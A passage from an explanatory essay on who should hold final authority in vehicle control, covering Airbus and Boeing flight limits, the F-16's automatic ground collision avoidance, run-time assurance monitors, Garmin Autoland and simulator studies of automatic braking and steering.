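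Airbus also argued that its design keeps aircraft out of situations where a pilot would need to exceed a limit. The two sides disagreed over a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that lost thrust in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. Its autopilot held altitude while the speed fell, until it reached the limit of its authority and disconnected. The aircraft rolled over and fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000. The crew pulled about 5 g to recover, which tore off large parts of the tail. They landed in San Francisco.

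Critics of hard limits cited the case as proof that pilots sometimes need more than 2.5 g. John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, told Aviation Today that an Airbus would have given up altitude to keep its speed, so the upset would never have developed. That is plausible for this accident, but his argument doesn't cover upsets with an outside cause, such as another aircraft's wake. Rogers replied that Airbus's own software includes a special law for abnormal attitudes, so its designers evidently expected aircraft to leave the envelope occasionally.

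### The case for an override

Rogers accepts that envelope protection prevents accidents but objects to limits that pilots cannot override. For such a limit, the designer has to foresee every situation in which exceeding it would be right, and any omission replaces pilot error with designer error. US rules make the pilot the final authority over the aircraft, and Rogers argues that a designer should not take that authority away in advance.

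He gives examples of designers who failed to predict how their aircraft would behave. The F-16 entered a type of deep stall that its designers had not predicted. Its flight control system did not allow enough control movement for recovery, so the pilot's last option was to eject. The designers later added a manual override. On the Airbus A300, engineers assumed that the aircraft would never roll faster than 40 degrees per second and made the displays reset if it did. One A300 did roll that fast during an upset, and the crew temporarily lost every display.

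Neither example involves an Airbus fly-by-wire limit, but the general point still holds that comparing channels can reveal a broken computer but not a mistaken assumption built into both. In a project on monitoring normal-mode control laws, EASA acknowledges that such errors are difficult and sometimes impossible to detect, and that manufacturers rely mainly on disciplined development to avoid them.

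Rogers's most concrete complaint is that Airbus pilots cannot use all the available lift. An airliner's structure must withstand 50% more than its 2.5 g limit, or about 3.8 g, and a lightly loaded airliner might withstand more. An A320 that weighs 169,750 pounds at take-off carries about 636,600 pounds of load at 3.75 g. At a descent weight of 130,000 pounds, the same load is 4.9 g. Rogers admits that engineers had not shown the A320 could survive 4.9 g, and that the rules require it to withstand only about 3.8 g. But a pilot about to hit the ground has little reason to protect the wings, because "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact."

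In a shallow dive at constant speed, the height an aircraft loses while pulling out is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (load factor - 1). Compared with pulling out at 2.5 g, 3 g therefore reduces the height lost by about a quarter, and 3.5 g reduces it by about 40%. Rogers proposed a sidestick button that would allow an extra half g with one press and another half g with a second.

Lauber objected that an extra half g could take a pilot "from an incipient stall right into a stall". This is a real danger at moderate speeds, though not at higher ones. A wing that can just produce 2.5 g at 1.6 times its stalling speed needs about 1.7 times its stalling speed to produce 3 g, and would stall if the pilot demanded 3 g at a lower speed. But the objection applies only if the button removes the angle-of-attack limit as well as raising the load-factor limit, because the angle-of-attack limit protects against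 stalling.

His other objection is harder to answer. Airline pilots may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career, and nobody had the data to write a procedure for the button or train people to use it. Whether the button would save lives depends on how often pilots would press it when they needed to and how often they would press it in a panic, and neither side had those numbers. Rogers's committee called its preference for soft limits a subjective judgement, based on the possibility of situations that designers had not foreseen.

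### Boeing's own hard limits and the sidestick problem

Boeing and Airbus differ less than they first appear to, because the 777's computers also move the controls without a pilot's command. If one engine produces much less thrust than the other at any speed above 80 knots, including during the take-off run, the computers apply rudder to keep the aircraft straight. Bartley maintains that no such function limits the pilot's actions. By that test, the manufacturers differ in whether the pilot or the computers have final authority, rather than in how much the computers do.

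Boeing does impose one hard limit, which Rogers criticises strongly. On lighter versions of the 777, the engine computers capped thrust at the level the airline had bought. The same engine could produce about 10,000 pounds more, but the crew could not use the extra thrust even in an emergency. One A319 operator likewise capped thrust at 22,000 pounds per engine on an aircraft certified for 23,500. The McDonnell Douglas MD-90, by contrast, let pilots push the throttles through a stop to get emergency thrust. These caps existed largely to save fuel and reduce engine wear, so protecting pilots from their own mistakes is a weak justification for them.

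Airbus may also have chosen hard limits for a mechanical reason. A large column moves far enough for the force of a soft limit to build up gradually, while a sidestick has much less travel. Rogers cites unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, an aviation research company, which suggested that rising forces work poorly on such small controllers. He concludes that Airbus may have had no choice but to use hard limits.

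That evidence is thin because nobody outside could check it, and the data have not improved much. The FAA's *FTHWG Phase 2 Final Recommendation Report* (2017) proposed common standards to replace the special conditions under which regulators had approved fly-by-wire aircraft one by one since the late 1980s. The working group included Airbus, Boeing and the pilots' union, and three members thought there was too little data to support the proposed maximum and minimum forces for sidesticks. An override need not depend on force, though, because a button would work equally well on a small stick.

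Rogers wanted to combine the two designs by setting hard limits that a pilot can reach with one full pull on the controls, while still letting the pilot deliberately exceed them.

### How Airbus crews can now leave normal law

In 1999, Rogers complained that Airbus pilots had no ready way to put the aircraft into direct law. Pilots still have no single switch for this, but Airbus and the regulators have since approved a way to leave normal law when the angle-of-attack protection activates by mistake.

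The reason was a common-cause failure, in which probes freeze together. Suppose two freeze at the same angle during a climb. As the aircraft speeds up, its Mach number rises and the computers lower the threshold, alpha prot, until it drops below the frozen reading. The computers then push the nose down, although the actual angle of attack is not too high. The reading stays frozen, but the dive can raise the Mach number and lower the threshold further, so the nose-down command continues. In the worst case, the pilot cannot stop it even with full back stick.

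After two probes jammed on an A321, regulators required airlines to add an emergency procedure to the flight manuals in December 2014. FAA (2015), a directive from the US regulator, contains the version for the A330 and A340. If the aircraft is above its lowest selectable speed and keeps pitching down while the pilot pulls back on the stick, the crew must immediately turn off two of the three air data references, the units that process readings of speed, altitude and angle of attack. They should do the same if, in steady, level flight, the alpha prot band on the speed display permanently covers the band for the lowest selectable speed, an overlap that can reveal the fault before the nose drops.

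Turning off two working sources leaves only one, and normal law needs at least two that agree, so the computers have to drop the protection. *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes*, a forum copy of a 2012 Airbus bulletin, states that the purpose is "to revert to alternate law". The crew loses the autopilot and autothrust for the rest of the flight, and may get false stall warnings if the remaining probe is also blocked.

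This meets part of Rogers's demand. Pilots can now disable a malfunctioning limit, though they must recognise the fault and operate two switches while the aircraft is diving. They still cannot get the extra lift he wanted, because on the A330 and A340 the load-factor limit remains in alternate law.

Airbus and the regulators have also treated the procedure largely as a stopgap until better equipment is available. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018) required airlines to replace the more vulnerable probes on the A320 family, and allowed them to delete the procedure from the manual once an aircraft had suitable probes and newer software in its elevator and aileron computers. In 2019, the FAA required software that is better at detecting blocked probes. But new software can also introduce faults. Airbus later told operators to replace one version, L104, with its predecessor in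 many elevator and aileron computers because, in the worst case, L104 could move the elevators without a command and overstress the aircraft.

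## Systems that take control of an aircraft from its pilot

An Airbus in normal law can still fly into a mountain, because its computers limit the pilot's commands but do not choose where the aircraft goes. Some fighters and small aircraft now have systems that can take control on their own if the pilot is unconscious or has not seen the terrain ahead. The US Air Force began fielding one such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters in autumn 2014.

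### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) attributes a quarter of the US Air Force fighters destroyed over the previous forty years to such accidents.

The Air Force first tried warnings. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to understand it and manoeuvre, so it also comes in many dives that the pilot has under control. Some pilots learned to ignore it, and others missed it because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. Extra training did not help. An automatic recovery, like Inagaki and Sheridan's automatic brakes, can start later than a warning.

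Griffin and colleagues, who worked on the design, describe how it works:

1. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g from its present position.
2. It finds the aircraft's position on a stored digital map and scans the terrain ahead, usually in a fan shape that bends into any turn. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the ground.
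3. It lays the predicted recovery over this side view. As long as the recovery would clear the ground with a safety buffer, the computer does nothing.
4. As soon as any part of the predicted recovery touches the buffered terrain, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up at 5 g.
5. Once the aircraft is going to clear the terrain, the manoeuvre ends and the pilot has control again.

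The F-16's computer checks whether a 5 g pull-up would still keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, rather than whether its current path leads into the ground, as it does in any steep dive. The pilot can keep diving for as long as the pull-up would still work.

The engineers also had to decide how late the system should act. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. For each recovery, the engineers measured how much longer the pilot could have waited before the aircraft would just scrape the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a later intervention by the system does not count as a nuisance.

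In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning and three increasingly urgent radio calls from the instructor had no effect. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At about 900 feet per second, an aircraft loses roughly 1,400 feet in 1.5 seconds.

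### Why preventing collisions comes last

Auto GCAS has three main requirements, in order of priority: to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot's mission, and to prevent collisions. If two conflict, the higher one takes precedence, even if the system then does nothing while the aircraft heads for the ground.

Auto GCAS must first do no harm, because a 5 g manoeuvre at the wrong moment can cause a crash. If the navigation unit fails and gives a false attitude, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Software in the flight controls therefore monitors the parts that Auto GCAS depends on and blocks the recovery if one fails. The system also stays inactive during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, and when its angle of attack is very high.

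Not interfering with the pilot ranks second because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. In an invented example, a design that would prevent 99% of collisions prevents only about 66% across the fleet if a third of pilots switch it off because it annoys them. A design that intervenes less readily prevents 90% if every pilot leaves it on. A system that makes preventing collisions its last priority can therefore prevent more of them.

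The drawback is that some real collisions fall outside the protection. Auto GCAS does not act during landings, for example. Griffin and colleagues state that flight tests showed it could prevent all the F-16's past accidents of this type, but they count only those with the landing gear up. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to an open-source version, explains that the system should switch itself off if it cannot verify its attitude data. That is sensible if the pilot is awake, but it leaves an unconscious pilot with no protection.

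Before or during a flight, pilots can turn Auto GCAS off or choose a mode for low-level flying that has smaller safety buffers and gives less protection. They can also start a recovery themselves or interrupt one that has already begun. During a recovery, the software must be able to cancel ordinary stick movements, presumably because a disoriented pilot may be pulling the wrong way. The takeover is still a soft limit, because the pilot can end it by deliberately interrupting the manoeuvre.

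### Run-time assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of a design called run-time assurance. A primary controller, which can be a person, a complicated program or a neural network, proposes a command. A simpler monitor checks whether the command is safe, and if it isn't, a backup controller takes over. Engineers verify the monitor and usually the backup, but do not have to prove anything about the primary controller.

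Let x be the present state of the vehicle, such as its position and speed, and let u be the command that the primary controller proposes. F(x, u) is the state the vehicle will be in one time step later if it carries out that command. S is a set of safe states. The switching condition is:

- if F(x, u) is in S, carry out u
- otherwise, carry out the backup command.

S has to be a set of states from which the backup can keep the vehicle in S. It cannot include every state in which the vehicle has not yet crashed, because a car may be a metre from a wall and moving too fast to stop.

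Suppose a car's backup is to brake at 8 metres per second squared. The car can stop within a distance d if its speed is no more than √(2 × 8 × d), so the highest safe speed at 25 metres from a wall is 20 metres per second. The monitor checks ten times a second. If the driver held that speed, the car would be 23 metres from the wall at the next check, where the highest safe speed is 19.2 metres per second. The monitor therefore rejects the driver's command and brakes at 25 metres, and the car stops just short of the wall.

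Engineers often cannot write S as a formula for a vehicle as complicated as an aircraft. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the next state. It accepts the command if the simulated path avoids every hazard and ends in a state the vehicle can safely maintain indefinitely, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aircraft. Auto GCAS works similarly, but it predicts only as far as the end of its pull-up.

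The design guarantees that a vehicle that starts in S stays in S, whatever the primary controller does. At each step, either the proposed command leads to another state in S, or the backup replaces it with one that does. The proof doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so if that controller is a neural network, engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they retrain it.

The proof assumes that F describes the real vehicle, that the backup performs as predicted, and that the monitor receives the true state. If the car's sensor overstates the distance by 5 metres, the monitor will start braking at 20 metres instead of 25, and the car will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second. The engineers can fix this by subtracting 5 metres from every reading, but then the car will brake 5 metres too early whenever the sensor is right. Correcting for a bounded error therefore causes some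 nuisance activations. An unbounded error, such as one from a frozen probe, can invalidate the guarantee, so designers add checks for missing signals and implausible values. These checks are vulnerable to the same common-cause failures as the ones on an Airbus.

A vehicle may also face two hazards at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most critical hazard first, as a human pilot would, so it might fly into a forbidden zone to avoid hitting the ground. A single system that accounts for both hazards can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it takes more time and money to build.

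*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) argues for using run-time assurance with learned controllers, which it considers the most likely near-term way to certify a neural network until engineers can prove how one will behave. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines a neural-network flight controller with three guards. One prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area, another monitors limits such as angle of attack, and the third is a human safety pilot. The collision guard has to act before the pilot would feel the need to, or the pilot will keep taking over first. Auto GCAS acts only after the pilot would normally have acted, because the pilot is the primary controller.

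Another type of monitor finds the safe command closest to the one proposed. Its interventions are smaller and smoother than a full takeover by the backup, much like those of an Airbus limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies this method to the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

### Collision avoidance between aircraft

The US military and Lockheed Martin also developed Auto ACAS, a counterpart to Auto GCAS for avoiding other aircraft. It chooses among nine escape manoeuvres rather than using only one. A version that combines the two systems rules out any manoeuvre that would avoid the other aircraft but hit the ground.

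Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system, TCAS, which issues a command to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close. Crews usually fly these commands by hand, and they do not always comply. On some Airbus models, the autopilot, if already engaged, flies the command itself, and the pilot can disconnect it at any time. This removes the delay while the crew reacts, but it doesn't make the command more reliable. TCAS relies on the altitude that the other aircraft transmits, so a false altitude could cause a wrong command, whether the autopilot or the crew flies it.

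### Automatic descent and Emergency Autoland

In October 1999, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure. Its pilots did not answer air traffic controllers for nearly four hours before the plane crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, this accident inspired Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which can land a small aircraft without a pilot.

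After a loss of cabin pressure, the crew must put on oxygen masks and descend quickly. BGS's *Autoland in Practice*, an article from a flight school, describes the manual procedure in a Beechcraft King Air 200, a twin-engine turboprop. With masks on, the pilots bring the power levers to idle, push the propeller levers fully forward, then lower the flaps and landing gear as speed permits. At 25,000 feet, a person without oxygen can typically act usefully for three to five minutes. Garmin's Emergency Descent Mode starts the descent automatically when the pressure is abnormally low. If the mode stays active long enough, Autoland takes over.

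Autoland also activates if the pilot has not interacted with the aircraft for a certain time, or if anyone on board presses a button. The single-engine Epic E1000 AX has several such buttons around the cabin (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*).

Once active, Autoland engages the autopilot and autothrottle. It holds the wings level, or climbs if terrain is nearby, while it chooses an airport. The choice depends on factors such as runway size, wind, rain and the terrain along the route. Autoland broadcasts its intentions in a synthetic voice on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz, and on the airport's own frequency. It then flies the approach, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engines so that rescuers can approach.

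A pilot can cancel Autoland by disconnecting the autopilot. Garmin worried that frightened passengers might do this by accident, so it gave them a touchscreen for talking to air traffic controllers, which keeps their hands away from the flight controls and the disconnect button.

Autoland cannot go around, meaning break off a landing and try again, so a blocked runway would be a serious problem. Sweeney and Ali (2025), in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, add that it does not work if the aircraft has mechanical trouble, runs out of fuel or has jammed controls.

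Garmin also built Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than the automatic landing systems on airliners, which need two or three copies of key equipment. The FAA and its European counterpart broadly accepted this because Autoland was meant for aircraft whose pilots could no longer fly. If, for illustration, Autoland failed once in 1,000 landings, it would reduce a probable crash to a 0.1% risk when nobody on board could fly. But if a healthy crew would crash only once in a million landings, handing control to Autoland would make a crash 1,000 times more likely. The flight manual supplement for the King Air B200 accordingly limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation.

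Autoland has spread quickly since the FAA first certified it in May 2020, on the Piper M600. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft had it by October 2026, including nearly 250 retrofits. About 1,700 had it ten months earlier. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency, during which the pilots were conscious.

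### The King Air landing of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 operated by Buffalo River Aviation left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode and then Autoland engaged automatically, and the aircraft headed for Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

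AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* gives the fullest account of what followed. Autoland's automated voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing on runway 30 Right in 19 minutes. Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot who had just left the same airport, heard several of these messages on the emergency frequency. He then heard a person, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, say that the aircraft had lost cabin pressure. Barstad heard nothing more from this person after a couple of calls.

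The tower treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio. A controller cleared it to land on any runway and told another pilot that the airport was closed. The King Air flew a wide circle to the south-east, lined up with runway 30 Right and landed safely. KOAA, a local television station, reported that the whole flight lasted a little over 30 minutes. The next day, the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet.

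Early news reports repeated that the pilot had been incapacitated. Buffalo River Aviation denied this and said both pilots had chosen to leave the system engaged while they monitored it. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The company also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of the emergency systems and said the pilots were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

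This explanation is plausible. Flying by hand would have added work to an emergency that the crew did not yet understand, and the illustrative one-in-a-million risk for a healthy crew on an ordinary flight does not apply to a crew wearing masks in icy cloud over mountains. But the explanation comes from the operator, and the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its report. They may also have lacked information they needed to supervise the system. For example, they could not have learned from the flight manual supplement that Autoland cannot go around.

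The design also limited the crew's use of the radio. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of them saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else on the radio replied that the crew would have to cancel Autoland to switch to another. Garmin had planned for passengers who needed to reach a controller, but had given less thought to what a conscious pilot would want.

The FAA said it was investigating, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said it was gathering information to decide whether to investigate. Neither appears to have published any findings. The landing shows that Autoland can work outside a test, but one success is little evidence of how often it will.

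### Time, evidence and cancelling

The systems differ in how much time a human would still have to act, what they treat as a sign that the pilot cannot fly, and how the pilot can regain control.

| System | Time left for a human to act | Evidence of incapacity it needs | How the pilot regains control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Under about 1.5 seconds | Only that the pilot has not pulled up | Interrupts the recovery, or waits for it to end |
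| Autopilot-flown TCAS commands | Seconds | None | Disconnects the autopilot |
| Emergency Descent Mode | Minutes without oxygen, longer with it | None; low cabin pressure is enough | Disconnects the autopilot |
| Autoland, automatic | Usually minutes | No pilot interaction for some time, or a prolonged emergency descent | Disconnects the autopilot |
| Autoland, by button | Depends on the emergency | The judgement of whoever presses it | Disconnects the autopilot |

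Auto GCAS waits to take control until an alert pilot would already have acted. The lack of action is then strong evidence that something is wrong, so the system does not need to detect whether the pilot is conscious. If the pilot was in fact alert, the mistaken takeover usually lasts only a few seconds.

Autoland relies on a weaker inference and keeps control for much longer. On the King Air, the crew let the automatic descent continue because they found it useful, but the system treated them as incapacitated. The error closed an airport and misinformed controllers about who was able to fly. Cancelling Autoland would have corrected the error but also ended the help the crew wanted. Garmin could let a conscious crew change frequency and correct the incapacitation message while Autoland keeps flying. The company says it will use what it learns from activations to improve the system.

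## Flight tests and simulator experiments on who should have control

Airbus and Boeing argued about hard and soft limits for years before anyone outside the two companies compared them in flight. In the late 1990s, the Air Line Pilots Association flew the same emergency manoeuvre in one aircraft with each kind of limit. Researchers at the University of Tsukuba in Japan have since given drivers in a simulator a similar choice between limits they can override and limits they can't. A recent European project tested what happens when one of an airliner's two pilots is asleep.

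### Terrain escapes in an A330 and a 777

The union's pilots flew an A330-200, which has hard limits, at Airbus's test centre in Toulouse, and a 777-300, which has soft limits, at Boeing's in Seattle. In both aircraft, they pulled up as if the ground were ahead. Rogers compares the standard pull of 3 degrees per second, developed for older aircraft, with pulling the stick fully back in the A330 or pulling rapidly in the 777.

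| Aircraft and configuration | Height lost with the standard pull | Height lost with the full or rapid pull |
|---|---|---|
| A330, on approach | 75 feet | 35 feet |
| 777, on approach | 50 feet | 67 feet |
| A330, flaps and gear up | 68 feet | 40 feet |
| 777, flaps and gear up | 80 feet | 60 feet |

In the A330, pulling the stick fully back cut the height lost on approach by about half, from 75 feet to 35. A table in the same report gives 82 and 52 feet instead, which would make the reduction a little over a third. The full pull was clearly better on either set of figures, and the pilots needed no special training to do it. In the 777, the rapid pull reduced the height lost by 20 feet with the flaps and gear up but increased it by 17 feet on approach. Rogers's conclusion that an aggressive pull "generally" worked better in the 777 therefore rests on mixed results.

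The figures are weaker evidence of which aircraft is better, because the two aircraft entered the manoeuvre at different speeds and the pilots were few and not type-rated (qualified to fly either model). With the better technique for each aircraft, the A330 loses 35 or 52 feet on approach and the 777 loses 50. With the flaps and gear up, the A330 loses 40 feet and the 777 loses 60. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute falls 20 feet in less than a second, so a slightly slower reaction would cancel the A330's 20-foot advantage.

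Rogers found no distinct advantage for either aircraft in open-loop performance, which is how the aircraft responds to a fixed input. The A330 did better in closed-loop tests, in which the pilot keeps adjusting the controls to reach a target. Pilots reached the intended pull-up faster in the A330, and their results varied less.

Consistency matters because a pilot about to hit a mountain gets only one attempt. But the choice of pilots may have favoured the A330, because holding its stick against the stop takes little practice. A 777 pilot has to hold the nose at a mark on the display, and an experienced 777 crew might do that more accurately than a visiting pilot.

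The team still preferred soft limits after the flights. The flights could not test its argument that hard limits might do harm in unforeseen situations, because a test plan contains only situations that somebody has thought of. The flights did show that hard limits help in a familiar emergency, and this finding is more persuasive coming from a team that preferred the other design.

The same report includes simulator runs on a different kind of hard limit, the thrust cap in some airlines' engine computers. On take-off through one type of wind shear (a sudden change in the wind), a 777 with 74,000 pounds of thrust per engine lost 380 feet on average, and one with 90,000 pounds lost 200. On approach, the losses were 233 and 185 feet. The 180-foot difference on take-off is several times larger than any difference between the pull-up techniques. However, Rogers puts the capped engine's highest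 rating at 84,600 pounds, so removing the cap would have added only about two-thirds as much thrust as the simulation did.

### Automatic braking and blocked steering

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, compared warnings with automatic action in a driving simulator that moves with the simulated car. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Ten students drove at about 80 kilometres per hour on a simulated motorway. Every three seconds, a voice asked them to add two numbers, which took up some of the attention they needed to predict the traffic.

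In one scenario, the driver's lane was closed ahead, and a faster car was in the blind spot just as the driver had to move over. The automatic system imposed a hard limit by cancelling the driver's steering and keeping the car in its lane. In the other scenario, a car cut in from the next lane and braked sharply, and the system applied the brakes. Each driver faced each scenario twice with each type of support.

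| Danger | Crashes without support | Crashes with a spoken warning | Crashes with automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen car in the next lane | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 (steering blocked) |
| Car cuts in and brakes | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 (automatic braking) |

The drivers then rated the systems on a ten-point scale. They found automatic braking as acceptable as a warning. They thought blocking the steering was about as effective as a warning but significantly less acceptable.

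Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The 2007 paper suggests another explanation, reporting that drivers accepted automatic action as long as it could not surprise them. A driver who sees a car cut in expects to brake, but one who has not seen a car in the blind spot does not know why the steering has stopped working.

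The explanations call for different remedies. If drivers dislike being surprised, the system could keep its hard limit and announce what it is doing. If they dislike being stopped, only an override will satisfy them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because blocking the steering both surprised drivers and stopped them.

The crash counts also test the probability model of lane changes. The model predicts that a hard limit prevents every crash if the computer makes no errors about the traffic or the driver. The simulated computer made none, but three crashes still happened with the hard limit, so the assumption that a protective action always works once triggered failed even in a simulator. The hard limit did no better than the warning, although a difference of two crashes among ten drivers means little. Inagaki and Sheridan later summarised the research as showing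 that warnings prevented fewer accidents than automatic action when drivers disregarded the warnings. That is almost true by definition, and in this experiment drivers who received warnings crashed only three times in 40 encounters.

In a later Tsukuba experiment on cars in the blind spot, drivers accepted a hard limit as readily as a soft one, and the hard limit prevented more collisions than either the soft limit or a warning.

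### Stiffer steering and the wrong car

In *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) replaced the hard limit with a soft one that made the steering wheel slightly heavier. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* gives the crash counts for four traffic situations, each with ten encounters per type of support. Drivers crashed in 18 of 40 encounters without support, 4 of 40 with a warning and 2 of 40 with the heavier wheel.

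The totals combine situations with different results. When the only danger was a car in the blind spot, all ten encounters without support ended in a crash, compared with four with a warning and none with the stiffer wheel. In two other situations, a second car was visible in the mirror behind the hidden one. In those, there were no crashes with the warning and two with the stiffer wheel.

In Itoh's interpretation, a driver felt the wheel stiffen and attributed this to the visible car. The driver presumably judged that there was enough room and turned the wheel harder. Two crashes are too few to show that a warning works better in such traffic, but they reveal a weakness of soft limits. Drivers can only override well if they know what the machine has detected, and a heavy steering wheel indicates danger without showing where it is. The Tsukuba group also tried a side mirror that turned to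 show the blind spot, which helped drivers recognise the hidden car.

### A month of practice

Most of these drivers were new to the systems they were judging. Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, had 42 people drive in the Tsukuba simulator once a week for four weeks. They had to overtake slower cars, sometimes when another car was in the way. In each session, every driver faced four of these dangers, for 168 dangerous manoeuvres in total.

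The system used both kinds of limit. If the other car was hidden in the blind spot, the computer disconnected the steering wheel from the tyres and steered away. If the other car was partly visible beside the driver or approaching fast from behind, the system sounded an alarm and made the wheel harder to turn, but the driver could still steer. If the other car was approaching fast, the system also slowed the driver's car.

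| Session | Support and preparation | All crashes | Car in blind spot (hard limit) | Car partly visible (soft limit) | Fast car behind (soft limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 77 of 168 | 35 of 42 | 21 of 84 | 21 of 42 |
| 2 | System, with a two-page manual | 26 of 168 | 9 of 42 | 1 of 84 | 16 of 42 |
| 3 | System, with half an hour of illustrated training | 8 of 168 | 1 of 42 | 0 of 84 | 7 of 42 |
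| 4 | System, with half an hour of practical training | 0 of 168 | 0 of 42 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 42 |

The study counted a crash whenever the cars came within one second of colliding. Even the hard limit did not prevent every crash in the second session, because the drivers still controlled their speed.

In the second session, the soft limit reduced crashes from 21 to one when part of the other car was visible nearby, but only from 21 to 16 when a fast car was approaching from behind. A driver who felt resistance and saw part of a car alongside had good reason to give way. The fast car looked a safe distance away, so a driver who misjudged its speed had reason to think the system was wrong. The system made the wheel stiffest in this case, but the extra resistance did not make up for the driver's doubt. A soft limit seems to be weakest when the driver is confident but mistaken, which is the case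 for which designers choose hard limits.

In the second session, the drivers also turned the wheel further in dangerous manoeuvres, by an average of about 10 degrees, compared with 6 without any support. Muslim and Itoh attribute this to a poor understanding of what the system was doing. By the fourth session, the average had fallen to about 2 degrees.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from training, because everyone took the four sessions in the same order and much of the gain could have come from practice with the same few dangers. Ratings of trust and acceptance rose in the third session but fell in the fourth, even though nobody crashed in that session.

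Ordinary drivers won't get this much practice. Inagaki points out that users have little chance to learn how an emergency-only system behaves, because it acts so rarely. The participants completed about 40 drives in a month, while a car owner might go years without feeling the car resist a lane change. The 26 crashes in the second session are therefore probably a better guide to real use than the zero in the fourth, though even the second-session drivers had practised with the system shortly before the test.

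### Machine errors and fear

The experiments of 2007 and 2008 included no false dangers, so they could not measure the harm of taking control by mistake. Itoh describes experiments on the opposite error, in which a warning fails to sound. These experiments compared two alarms for a car ahead that suddenly brakes. One calculated the stopping distance and sounded early. The other sounded when that driver, on average, would have braked anyway. When the car ahead braked hardest, distracted drivers crashed ten times in 200 without an alarm, three times with the alarm timed to the driver and never with the early one.

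The early alarm is better on those figures, but it seems to have changed how people drove. Drivers began to brake when they heard the alarm rather than when the situation looked dangerous. In an earlier experiment, drivers who had got used to early alarms braked significantly later when the alarm failed. With the personal alarm, drivers braked at about the same time as they did with no alarm, so they had probably not come to depend on it.

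Itoh's results suggest that the delay built into the F-16's Auto GCAS may keep pilots from relying on the system, as well as avoid annoying them. But the delay also leaves a smaller safety margin in each emergency. Whether an early or a late alarm saves more lives depends on how often the alarm fails, so an experiment in which it always works will make the early alarm look better.

Pilots can also miss the machine's errors. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), airline pilots flew simulated landing approaches by giving the autopilot an angle of descent. During one approach, an experimenter secretly switched the autopilot to a mode that controls the rate of descent instead, and the aircraft began to descend much too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not notice the high descent rate before the aircraft was significantly off its path.

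Twelve pilots is a small sample, but a result this bad would be very unlikely if most pilots could catch this error in time. The result covers only one error with one set of displays, so it doesn't show how often pilots miss mistakes in general. These pilots had final authority and could have corrected the descent if they had noticed it, but nothing prompted them to intervene.

None of the participants in these simulators was in danger. Muslim and Itoh even prevented their drivers from seeing or feeling a crash, so that it would not affect their later driving. Real fear could change the results in either direction. A frightened pilot may freeze, which strengthens the case for automatic action, but may also push through a soft limit that a calm pilot would respect, or fight a system that has correctly taken control.

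### Flying an airliner with one pilot

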